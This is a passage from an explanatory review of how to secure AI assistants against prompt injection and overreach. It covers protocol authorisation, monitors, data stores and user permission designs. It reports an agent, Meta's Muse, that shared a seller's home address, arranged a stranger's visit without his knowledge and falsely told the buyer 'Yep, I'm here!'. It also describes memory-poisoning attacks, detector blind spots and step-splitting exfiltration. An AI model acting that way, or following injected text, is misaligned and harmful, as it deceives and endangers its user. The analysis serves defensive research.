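If injected text changes the delivery address or adds a gift card after step 2, the signature no longer matches. The user still has to read the cart, and the assistant must not be able to control the screen that shows it.

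For purchases made while the user is absent, the user signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a type of product, a maximum price and an expiry date. This protects the user less, because if the mandate allows running shoes for up to $150, a malicious web page can still steer the assistant to a bad pair at $149. The same technique would work for email, with the user signing the recipient and attachment, but people send far more messages than payments and would soon tire of signing them.

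### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) would be an obvious place for such rules, since so many assistants use it to reach their tools. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the current version from 28 July. That version uses OAuth, but it makes much of the protection optional, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) set out:

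| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Support authorisation at all | Optional |
| With authorisation: accept only tokens issued for this server | Mandatory |
| With authorisation: never pass on a token meant for another service | Mandatory |
| Request only the scopes that the job needs | Recommended |
| Let a human refuse tool calls | Recommended |
| Show the user a tool's inputs before the call | Recommended |

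The mandatory rules prevent a malicious server that receives a user's token from presenting it to the user's mail provider and reading their mail. But they apply only to servers reached over the web. A server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from its environment, where other processes under the same account can usually read them.

The procedure for missing scopes works against least privilege. If an assistant with a token for reading files tries to write one, the server returns an error that names the missing scope, and the assistant should then normally ask the user for more access. The new request covers the missing scope and every scope the assistant has requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it needs elsewhere. Over months of varied jobs, the token will therefore tend to gain permissions. In case A, a user who had carefully granted only read access might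 get a request for permission to send mail while waiting for the summary. If they approved it, the assistant could send mail during later jobs too.

Consent has an even weaker basis. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification stated that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and left it to developers to build consent into their applications. That sentence very probably remains in the current specification, because the June 2026 draft kept it and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of differences from the 2025 version, includes no change to the consent principles. The draft also requires "explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but with a lower-case "must", which the draft treats as binding only in capitals.

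A server can't tell whether a human approved a message it receives from the runtime. The protocol's July version lets a server pause a call and ask for confirmation, and the database company Supabase plans to use this before a query deletes data. But the answer comes back through the runtime, so an attacker who controls the runtime can answer yes. Requiring a signature from a separate device would prevent this.

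The other changes in July made authorisation more reliable without changing what it covers. For example, an assistant must now check which authorisation server sent a reply, if the reply names one, and must not reuse its client credentials with a different server. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the changes as refinements of existing OAuth ideas. The specification's token rules are binding, contrary to a draft on MCP's vulnerabilities posted at the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards), which claims that the specification has no binding security requirements. However, a server that omits authorisation altogether still conforms to the specification.

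### Identifying the agent

A service can treat assistants differently from people only if it can recognise them. In MCP, a program should include its name and version in each request, but any program can send any name. An OAuth token identifies the application more reliably, but it doesn't usually show which of the application's agents or sub-agents made the request.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up this problem in February 2026 with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft plan for a project at its cybersecurity centre. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that the project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth instead of inventing new ones. It would also examine logs that trace each action to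 the agent that performed it and then to the person who delegated the authority. Such logs wouldn't prevent an agent from sending out the tax return, but they would help an investigator afterwards.

The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a talk on NIST's next steps scheduled for November. The underlying standards are unfinished too. OAuth 2.1, on which MCP relies, was still an IETF draft in March 2026, as AuthZed's *MCP OAuth 2.1 Authentication* notes. The method MCP now prefers for identifying client applications, in which an application publishes a description of itself at a web address it controls, was also still an IETF draft.

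Adoption is voluntary and can be slow. AuthZed cites a test by Obsidian Security of 660 authorisation endpoints, in which only 4% supported dynamic client registration, the older way for an unknown application to identify itself. MCP has since deprecated that method, so the figure is weak evidence of support for the new one, but it does show that services may not support a mechanism even when it is in a specification.

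### Amazon v. Perplexity

Assistants can also avoid these protocols by using websites as a person would. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a program to a website, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

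Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court ruled provisionally for Amazon. It considered the access by Perplexity's agents probably unlawful because Amazon had not authorised it, even if the customers had. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that the court barred the agents from Amazon's protected systems and ordered Perplexity to delete customer data they had collected there.

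The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction on 4 August. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the court held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity "accesses" its computers, because the user does so with the help of Perplexity's tool. The institute had filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the laws. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case now returns to the district court. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* notes that the August ruling covers only the facts in the record so far and sets no general principle for AI agents.

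Such an assistant works through the user's own login session, which has no scopes, so a user who wanted it to compare prices but never buy could not get Amazon's server to enforce that limit. A separate interface with scopes would solve this problem, but a shop has little reason to offer one to assistants it wants to keep out. The dispute also weakens the case for relying on the receiving service to protect users, because the service's rules may protect its own business more than its customers.

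### A data store separate from the assistant

In December 2025, the security researcher Bruce Schneier proposed moving each person's data to a personal data store, separate from any AI system, from which assistants would have to request the data they need. The store would collect data from many sources and serve models from different companies. Its owner could decide who gets which data and under what circumstances, withdraw access quickly, and see who had used the data.

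Schneier argues that building AI models and protecting data require different expertise, so each can improve faster if they are separate. A separate data store can also be far simpler than an assistant, which makes it a better candidate for a reference monitor. His main concern is integrity, meaning that the data are correct and nobody has tampered with them. A store that controls writing as well as reading could stop an injected instruction from adding a false memory, and the user could inspect and correct the data the assistant relies on. Schneier is commercially involved, through the company Inrupt, in extending Solid, Tim Berners-Lee's protocol for letting people control their own data.

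The store protects only the copies it holds. In case B it could withhold the home address until the user confirms a pickup, but the assistant could still find the address in the user's mail. Moving the mailbox into the store would help, but the assistant would still need to read the messages. Once the store releases a message, the text enters the model's input, and the store cannot control where it goes next.

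### Conditions that travel with the data

Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to extend control past that point with "sticky policies", conditions that stay attached to data when it moves. In a typical design, the sender encrypts a file and attaches a rule, such as "only for preparing this year's tax return, delete by June". The recipient has to request the key from a separate service, which checks who is asking and whether they accept the rule. The service can refuse a stranger, so the attacker in case A would receive a file they couldn't open, provided the assistant never held the decrypted copy.

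Some conditions concern what a service computes from the data. A user might let a budgeting assistant learn how much they spend each month but not what they paid a particular clinic. A filter on the output doesn't help much here, because the number 240 looks the same whether it is a monthly total or a single bill. *Data Flow Control* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, makes this argument about output filters in general. Its system rewrites each database query so that the database itself enforces rules about how a result may be derived. In tests on five database systems, this added almost no running time. The principle resembles the labels inside a single application, but the database does the checking, so it covers every assistant that sends a query.

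All such conditions depend on the recipient's software. Once a recipient has the key, it can decrypt the file, copy the contents and ignore the deletion date. The key service could require attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what software the recipient's machine is running, and release the key only to programs known to obey the conditions. Otherwise the conditions are only promises by the recipient, which a contract or a privacy law may help enforce after a violation.

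Neither method works on a human recipient, such as the buyer in case B, who can remember the address or photograph the screen. The marketplace could still enforce the condition before disclosure by keeping the pickup address in a separate field and releasing it only when both sides have confirmed a time. Confirming would require a scope that the assistant doesn't have. This wouldn't stop the assistant from typing the address into the chat.

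## Can a lower layer tell proper use from misuse?

A marketplace's server can detect an address in a chat message, but it can't easily determine whether the seller wanted to share it. Kernels have the same problem with files, and mail providers have it with emails. Critics of lower-layer protection think this is unavoidable, because whether an action is proper depends on facts about the user that these layers don't have. Supporters reply that a lower layer needs only a few of those facts, and that the layers above can pass them down.

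### The end-to-end argument

The critics' reasoning goes back to *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, which Saltzer, Reed and Clark published in 1984. They argued that a network can't completely perform a function that requires knowledge only the programs at the two ends have. A partial version in the network may still be useful, for instance to improve performance.

Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. Even if the network checks every packet, a disk error or a software bug can damage the file before it enters the network or after it leaves, so the receiving program still has to check the whole file against the original. Programmers at MIT learned this from a network that checked data on each link between machines. One machine swapped a pair of bytes about once every million bytes while copying data between its own buffers, where no link check applied. Over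 time, the swaps corrupted the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printouts.

The kernel and the mail provider lack information about whether the user wants the personal assistant to send this message to this person now, so neither can completely separate proper use from misuse.

Lower layers still have a role in security, which Saltzer, Reed and Clark themselves described. Encryption by the network can't replace encryption by the programs at the ends, because the data are readable on the way between program and network. But a system that automatically encrypts everything leaving a computer can stop a faulty or malicious program from sending out readable data. Similarly, a kernel rule that keeps an assistant out of the tax folder limits the program at the end, and enforcing it doesn't require knowing what that program is trying to do.

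The argument also assumes that the ends act in their own interest. A program that receives a file benefits from checking it properly. But an assistant that has read a malicious email may be following the attacker's instructions, so leaving the decision to the model gives it to the component that is best informed but also easiest to deceive. The user has both the knowledge and the right interests, but can't check every action.

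### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider found another limit in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), and it applies at every layer. He considered a monitor that watches a single run of a program and can only stop it. Even if the monitor receives every step of the run, it can enforce a policy only if the policy meets two conditions:

- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
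- Every violation occurs at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can make up for it.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. Some rules that a user might want for an assistant are safety properties and others are not:

| Policy | Can the monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never email the tax return to an address the user hasn't approved | Yes | Sending the email is a definite step |
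| Eventually answer every message from the accountant | No | However long the assistant has waited, it may still answer |
| Never let a stranger's email affect whom the assistant writes to | No | Someone would have to compare this run with one in which the email was different |

Designers can replace a rule of the last kind with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. FIDES, for example, blocks consequential calls that depend on untrusted text, even when that text made no difference to the outcome. Such substitutes are easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found a leak in the interpreter that CaMeL uses.

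In case A, where an email asks for the user's tax return, the rule forbids sending the file to an unapproved address. In case B, where a buyer asks for the seller's home address, the rule forbids sharing it before the user has confirmed a pickup. A monitor of this kind can enforce both rules if it can recognise the file or home address and has a record of what the user approved. Its difficulty is missing information, which better software might supply.

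### When an attack and an update look the same

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested how well an operating system can tell proper use from misuse without that information. They studied attacks on an assistant's self-state, meaning its stored memory, instructions and settings. The assistant ran on the user's computer under an ordinary account. They assumed that injected text had already taken it over, but that the kernel, the monitoring software and the storage these relied on were still trustworthy.

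Their central idea is an overlap condition. Let R be a file in the self-state, L(R) the legitimate operations on it, and A(R) the operations that an attacker causes. For any operation x, let π(x) be the information about x that the monitor receives, such as the account, the file, the kind of operation and the change in size. An attack a overlaps with a legitimate update ℓ if

π(a) = π(ℓ), for some a in A(R) and ℓ in L(R)

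A monitor that decides only from this information has to give both operations the same answer.

Suppose an assistant's memory file contains the email address of the user's accountant. The accountant changes firms, the user tells the assistant, and the assistant updates the address. A week later, a forged email makes the assistant replace it with an attacker's address. Both times, the same operating system account overwrites a few bytes of the same file.

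The operating system might not detect the misuse by reading the new text either, because the attacker's address can look as ordinary as the accountant's. The difference is who supplied the address, and the kernel has no record of which part of the model's input led to the change. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to monitors that use only metadata about the current operation, and accept that a component with more context could tell proper use from misuse.

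### Preventing changes to the assistant's memory

The researchers first tried to protect a memory file, `MEMORY.md`, on Linux. Using the assistant's account, they attempted six operations: overwriting the file, adding to it, truncating it, replacing it with another file, deleting it, and changing its permissions before overwriting it.

| Protection | Attacks it blocked | Attacks that still worked |
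|---|---|---|
| Read-only file owned by the assistant | Overwriting, adding, cutting short | Replacing, deleting, changing permissions first |
| Read-only file owned by the administrator | The same three, and changing permissions first | Replacing, deleting |
| File marked immutable | All six | None |
| AppArmor profile | All six | None |
| Landlock rule | All six | None |

On Linux, making a file read-only protects it only weakly, because permission to delete or replace it depends on the folder that contains it. The immutable flag, AppArmor and Landlock prevented both, but they also blocked a direct update that the operator had approved.

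That drawback follows from the test's design. The approved update came from the same account and went to the same file as the attack, so a rule based only on the account and file had to allow both or block both. A system can avoid this problem by making approved updates look different. Chen and colleagues suggest sending them through a trusted broker, allowing them only during a separate update phase, or giving different parts of the self-state different rights. An assistant seldom needs to rewrite the rules it works under, so locking those files would cause little disruption. Its memory is harder to protect because it has to change during normal work.

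### Detecting attacks after the fact

Even if the operating system has to allow changes, it might be able to recognise the bad ones. Chen and colleagues collected 55 attack runs. In 35 of them, a model read poisoned content and then changed its own self-state. In the other 20, the researchers used the assistant's account to carry out operations directly, such as deleting a file or making it unreadable. They compared these with 60 ordinary runs covering coding, research, system operations and general assistance. In 32 of the ordinary runs, the assistant legitimately changed its self-state.

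| Detector | What triggers an alarm | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIDE | An unfamiliar sequence of six system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| AIDE | Any change to a self-state file | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | An operation that matches a rule about changing these files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| Statistics for each type of work | A write of unusual size or timing | 20 of the 23 it covers | 7 of 60 |
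| CART, a decision tree | A suspicious combination of size, timing and related features | 15 of the 23 it covers | 3 of 60 |

STIDE caught every attack, but it also raised an alarm in 97% of ordinary runs, so its alarm is nearly useless. AIDE detected changes to the self-state rather than attacks, since it raised false alarms in exactly those ordinary runs that changed the self-state.

CART raised far fewer alarms, but it worked only on writes whose size the system could measure. It missed all 32 attacks that didn't involve such writes and caught 27% of attacks overall. At its 5% false-alarm rate, an assistant that does 20 jobs a day would trigger about one false alarm a day. That rate is uncertain because the 60 ordinary runs came from only 20 scenarios, each repeated three times.

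Better logs wouldn't solve this problem. The researchers compared 21 successful attacks by a model with 21 clean runs of the same tasks. In all 42 runs, the operating system could identify the file that changed and trace the change to the assistant. In 13 of the attacks, the poisoned text came from a file, and the system could connect reading that file to the later change in 12 of them, as it could in all 13 matching clean runs. In the other eight, the text arrived in a message or from the network, so there was no file to trace.

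These results are strong evidence against relying on general-purpose detectors. They are weaker evidence against enforcement in the operating system, because the study did not include a detector that also received the assistant's current task and the purpose of each file. Chen and colleagues recommend building one.

### Restoring the assistant's memory

An operating system can also limit the damage by keeping backups. When the backups were kept under the assistant's own account, the researchers could recover from an ordinary attack, but not from one that also deleted the backups. Backups under a separate account survived, and the researchers used them to restore every byte after all eight attacks they tried.

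Each restoration in the main test also erased one legitimate change that the assistant had made after the backup. In everyday use the loss would depend on the type of work, because the average number of self-state files changed per session ranged from 0.15 for one type to 2.09 for another. Someone also has to choose which backup to restore. A recent one may already contain the attacker's change, while an older one loses more of what the assistant has learned since. Choosing correctly requires knowing when the attack began, which the detectors failed to show.

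### The keyboard sale in Toronto

Case B comes from a real incident. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Meta's Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out.

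Muse's permissions are less clear. Robb blames a standing setting for Marketplace messages and had expected Muse to ask for approval again before anyone visited, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Meta responded that Muse usually asks for permission, Constantin reported in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (2026). Meta was still investigating at the end of September. Sood noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) that Muse might have overstepped its permissions or acted on one it already had.

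Muse is a useful test because Meta had built much of what supporters of lower-layer protection ask for. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed the system to assume the agent may be under attack. The runtime and its tools run inside a container on the user's virtual machine. A process with administrator rights inside the container has only ordinary rights outside it, and the kernel blocks certain system calls. The agent never receives the user's real credentials. Outside the container, separate models and classifiers inspect the main model's inputs and outputs.

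Everything that leaves the machine passes through a component called Sentinel, which the agent can't override. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and asks the user if there is none.

Nothing in Robb's account suggests that any of these parts broke. The buyer didn't need to escape from a container or steal a credential, and his question contained no injected instruction. If Robb is right about the setting, Sentinel probably let the message through because its policy allowed replies to buyers. In that case, the check was in the right place, out of the agent's reach, but failed because the policy didn't distinguish between answering a buyer and inviting him over.

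Several layers could have made that distinction:

- **The model** had the conversation and could have asked Robb before accepting the pickup.
- **Sentinel** could have required approval for any message that contained his address.
- **Facebook Marketplace** could have made agreeing to a pickup a separate action that only the seller can confirm. Meta was well placed to add this because it runs both the marketplace and the assistant.
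- **The kernel** could have done nothing useful, because the message went over a connection that Muse needed for the sale.

Even a perfect rule about the address would have let "Yep, I'm here!" through, because a rule about data flows can only block disclosures, and that message disclosed no true information about Robb. Telling a stranger at the door that someone was home was still a serious mistake. Preventing it would require a check on what the assistant may claim in its user's name, and the model is the most likely place for that check.

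Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* recommends that an agent without human supervision have at most two of three powers in a session: processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Code can enforce this limit by controlling which tools are available, without interpreting any messages. As a Marketplace seller, Muse had all three powers, so under the rule it needed human supervision, which a standing permission for replies would have removed.

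*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) draws a more radical conclusion about such failures. It argues that consent, contextual integrity (the view that information should flow by the norms of its setting) and similar ideas arose for systems with bounded and predictable behaviour, so researchers must rethink them for agents, not just refine them. The Toronto case supports this argument as it applies to consent, since agreeing to "replies" can commit a user to things they never imagined. It is weaker evidence against contextual integrity, which explains quite precisely what went wrong: the address went to the buyer before the seller had agreed. Muse had no way to pass that condition to the code that checked the message.

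### Writing a policy for each task

Conseca, a system that Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai designed, is an attempt to pass such conditions down. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works:

1. The user gives the assistant a task.
2. A policy generator receives the request, descriptions of the tools, and context that the developer considers trustworthy. It writes a policy for this task only.
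3. The planner, the model that does the work, proposes an action.
4. Ordinary code checks the action against the policy and either runs it or refuses it with a reason.
5. After a refusal, the planner can propose something else or ask the user to confirm.

The generator interprets the request, while the code in step 4 only compares an action with a rule. In case A the user asks for a summary of new mail, so a sensible policy allows reading messages and forbids sending them. The attacker's email can influence the planner, but it can't change the policy, because the generator never reads the email.

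In case B, the policy could forbid any reply that contains the seller's street address, which would force the planner to ask the user first. Nothing the buyer writes could change that rule. But the model that generates the policy would have to include the rule, and for a local sale it might reasonably allow the seller to share an address at some point. Under Conseca, a model still makes this judgement, but it does so before strangers can interfere.

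*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that using a model to write or apply policies makes the trusted computing base unpredictable. Nothing ensures that the generated policy will grant only the access the task needs or respect the norms for sharing information. This is correct, so Conseca can guarantee that the planner's actions stay within the policy, but not that the policy matches what the user wants. Policies written by people also contain mistakes, and a developer can at least read and test a generated policy before anything runs, which isn't possible with a judgement a model makes mid-task.

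*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises another problem with Conseca, which judges actions one at a time. An attacker who controls the planner could choose steps that each look harmless. Suppose a policy lets the assistant move files between the user's online folders and share folders with friends. The assistant could move the user's tax return into the holiday photos folder, then share that folder with the attacker, who has posed as a friend.

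Rules about sequences could stop this. Schneider's conditions allow a monitor to use the whole history of a run, and CaMeLoT already checks the order of calls. Information-flow labels would also help, because the tax return would keep its list of permitted readers whatever folder it was in. But labels don't record the purpose of the task, so combining them with generated policies seems more promising than using either alone.

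According to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud now uses Conseca's approach in its platform for companies' agents to compare proposed tool calls with the user's intent and with plain-language rules. Such a check is harder to manipulate if a model turns the rules into code before the task starts, because an attacker's text then arrives too late to affect them. When a model instead interprets the rules again for every call, text in that call may influence the decision.

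Generated policies are weakest when the user's request gives little detail. "Sell my keyboard for at least $50, and ask me before anyone comes over" gives the policy generator explicit conditions to enforce. But if the request is "Deal with whatever is in my inbox", the appropriate actions depend almost entirely on the contents of the inbox, which the generator must not read.

### An experiment that would settle the question

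The dispute is partly about how often proper and improper actions look the same to a monitor, and how much extra information it takes to separate them. Researchers could measure both. They would record everything that a few hundred volunteers' assistants do for a month and have the volunteers mark each action as proper or improper. They would then group together all actions that look identical to a given monitor. Since the monitor must treat a whole group alike, stopping every misuse means blocking every group that contains one. The cost is

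C = the sum of p(g) over all groups g with at least one misuse

where p(g) is the number of proper actions in group g.

Suppose an assistant sends 100 replies to buyers. Ten contain the user's home address, and three of those were sent before the user had agreed to a pickup.

| Information the monitor receives | Proper replies it must block to stop all three leaks |
|---|---|
| A connection to the marketplace | 97 |
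| The text of each reply | 7 |
| The text, and whether the user has agreed to a pickup | 0 |

In this example, one extra fact is enough to make a simple rule correct every time. The experiment would show how often that is true of real tasks. It should add kernel metadata, the fields of each tool call, information-flow labels and a policy written for the task one at a time, and compare the results at each step. It should also compare these results with those of a model that reads the entire conversation.

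If actions are described in enough detail, each one becomes unique and C falls to zero, so a zero would be uninformative. The researchers would therefore have to write the rules using some volunteers' data and test them on data from others. They should also give attackers who know the rules time to adapt, because attackers will look for misuses that resemble common proper actions. The sample must be large, because showing with 95% confidence that a monitor wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of jobs takes about 300 independent ordinary jobs with none wrongly blocked, and many more if a few are.

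Supporters of lower-layer enforcement say that lower layers can be given enough information to tell proper use from misuse. They would be right if labels and a task policy stopped nearly all misuse while blocking few proper actions. If only the model with the full conversation could tell the difference, the critics would be right, and lower layers could only limit the damage. The answer will probably differ by task. A rule can check the recipients and amounts in payments and file transfers, but a chat with a buyer can go wrong in ways that no predefined field captures.

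## Can users set permissions that fit the task?

Even if a monitor can recognise a home address, someone still has to specify when the assistant may share it. In the Toronto keyboard sale, Muse may have acted on a standing setting that covered both answering a question about the keys and arranging a stranger's visit. If so, stricter enforcement would only have applied that setting more reliably. A useful permission has to express what the user wants in a form that code can apply, and setting it must not take more time than the assistant saves.

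### Six ways to give permission

Permission models differ mainly in when the user decides and how precisely. In case B, a buyer asks for the seller's home address before the seller has agreed to a pickup. The models would handle that request differently:

| Model | When the user decides | What happens in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Consent at installation | Before the assistant does anything | The user accepted access to messages and profile, so the address goes out |
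| Consent at first use | When the assistant first needs a type of access | The user approved the first reply to a buyer, which covers this one too |
| Consent for each action | Before every action | The user can stop the reply, if they read it |
| Rules in a formal language | In advance | A rule can hold back the address until the user confirms a pickup, if the user can write such a rule |
| Rules in plain language | In advance | The same rule works if the software translates it correctly |
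| Permissions predicted from past choices | Only when the software is unsure | The result depends on what the user shared in similar cases |

Consent at installation and at first use both come from phones. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before the user installed it. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during installation, and only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

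Phones have since largely moved to asking for permission when an app first needs something, such as the user's location. This works tolerably for an app that needs only a few things. But an assistant that books a flight may need a name, a date of birth, a payment card and a calendar within a minute, and nobody can list in advance what its next job will require. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, conclude that neither consent at installation nor consent at first use suits assistants, although consent at installation could still work for connecting an account.

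### Approving every action

The most cautious design asks the user about every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this design against two alternatives. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond those goals, for example by adding $12 travel insurance, reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

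| Design | Questions per person | Time spent on permissions | Actions beyond the task that were blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| A model reviews each action and passes some to the user | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| The user sets standing rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules | 39.6% |

Asking users to approve each action provides no guarantee by itself. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed two in five of the actions that nobody had requested. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant call the airport and 12 let it read private messages. None of these actions came from an attacker, and some participants may have welcomed the call, so the figures don't measure how often people would approve a theft.

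Each question took about eight seconds. At that pace, answering a question about each of 100 daily actions would take a user 13 minutes, and few people would keep reading carefully for that long. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short to measure fatigue over months. Interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that fatigue matters, because participants' supervision of agents varied with their trust, available time and tiredness.

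### Rules that the user writes in advance

Standing rules should reduce the number of questions and let people decide calmly, before the assistant is waiting for an answer. Some research systems accept very precise rules. Progent takes structured rules about tools and their arguments, and AgentSpec lets the user supply program code. But the user then has to learn a special notation, as Michael and Roesner (2026) point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission*.

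Yan's participants had a much simpler job. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten, so most of the rules left the decision for later.

When asked, these participants approved 67% of the actions beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Part of this gap arises because participants who had chosen "never" for a category weren't asked about it. But even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, 60% of the actions beyond the task went ahead. One possible reason is that people who have just written a rule feel protected and read the questions less critically.

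The comparison has two weaknesses. Yan recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, and the difference between that group and the model-reviewer group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The preference for "ask" is better supported. People may choose it because they can't judge "deleting something" without knowing what the assistant wants to delete.

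To apply a plain-language rule such as "never delete anything", the software also has to know which of the assistant's tools can delete things. Yan had a language model classify 120 tools, many of them ambiguous, by their names, descriptions and input fields. When a simulated user banned a category of action, the model missed 14% of the tools that belonged to it. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that triggered a block or a question from 4% to 7%. The experiment with people used classifications that Yan had checked by hand, so in a real product these errors would add to the users' own.

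In *AC4A* (2026), a system by Sharma and Grossman, the user can type a request to let the assistant see the calendar for July. A model turns the request into a formal permission, which the user can correct before it takes effect. Removing permissions is less straightforward because they can overlap. If a user has granted access to October and, separately, to the whole year, the assistant can still read October after the user deletes the October permission. AC4A leaves it to the user to notice this.

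### Predicting what the user would say

If people won't write decisive rules, software could infer rules from their earlier answers. Wu and colleagues first asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool, choosing between "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" and "never". In five questions, the tool requested data that the job didn't require.

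Nine in ten participants shared unneeded data in at least 15% of requests, and fewer than one in five made the right choice in 90% or more. Participants chose "always" more often for requests about entertainment (56%) than for those about finance (22%).

The predictor combines collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, with a language model that learns from examples in its prompt. It works in three steps:

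1. Collaborative filtering finds people who made similar choices and estimates what this user would decide.
2. The system adds the most confident of these estimates to a prompt, together with the user's own past decisions, age range, education, gender, and attitudes to AI and privacy.
3. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reads the prompt and answers "allow" or "deny" with a confidence score.

The predictor was right 85.1% of the time, but a program that always shared everything would have scored 69%, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data were "allow". With no record of the user's choices, the predictor scored 66.9%, slightly worse than that program. With the user's answers about one to four earlier tasks, it scored 77.7%.

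The predictor shared 15.2% of the data that users would have withheld and withheld 14.8% of the data they would have shared. For every 100 requests with the same mix of answers, this means about five unwanted disclosures and ten needless refusals. The disclosures are more serious because they are usually permanent, whereas a refusal may interrupt a booking, which the user can usually fix.

Whether to automate therefore depends on the data. Let e be the probability that an automatic grant is wrong, and L the harm of a wrong disclosure, measured in units of the annoyance of one question. Asking is better whenever

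e × L > 1

In the test, 7.2% of the automatic grants were wrong, so asking the user is better if a wrong disclosure is more than about 14 times as bad as having to answer a question. Sharing someone's taste in music is probably below that threshold, while sharing a passport number is far above it. The predictor already tended to withhold some sensitive data, refusing 87.5% of the requests for payment details that users would have allowed. It withheld less about social life, where it shared 23.3% of what users would have withheld.

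The system can also act only when it is confident and ask the user about the rest. With a strict confidence threshold, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 26% of the requests. Even that figure overstates how many decisions users would be spared, because Wu and colleagues tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers. More than half of the answers in the full study applied to one occasion only, much like the "ask" rules in Yan's experiment.

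Accuracy also varied between users. The predictions were perfect for 12.7% of them, but only 49% accurate for one user with very uneven preferences, about as good as a coin toss. The predictor also learns from people who often share more than a task needs, so a perfectly accurate version would reproduce their oversharing.

Conseca has a model write a policy for each task based on the current request instead of past choices. The two approaches could correct each other. For example, a user who always shares their passport number with airlines has no reason to share it when they only want the weather.

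### Comparing designs with simulated users

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing such designs under the same conditions. One part runs an assistant with interchangeable permission methods, and the other tests those methods automatically. The researchers built six permission assistants that give the user different roles, and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user.

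User input strengthened privacy and security considerably, and help from a model reduced the mental effort of making decisions. The results also depended on whether the simulated user behaved realistically, for instance by tiring of questions. No design was best in every scenario. Yan notes that when a Janus assistant turns one decision into a broader rule, the rule may not fit a later case.

Brigham and colleagues give an example of why the user's input is needed. Someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and perhaps only the user knows whether the sender is a cousin or a stranger. That can't be learned from any amount of past data about calendar permissions. But simulated users can't show how real people would respond to the hundredth such question, so Janus is better suited to ruling out bad designs than to proving that one works.

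### What 21 proposals have in common

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users influence an assistant's permissions. They looked for three properties that a good system should combine:

- **Low effort:** 12 of the systems reduce the work of stating permissions, through plain language or prediction.
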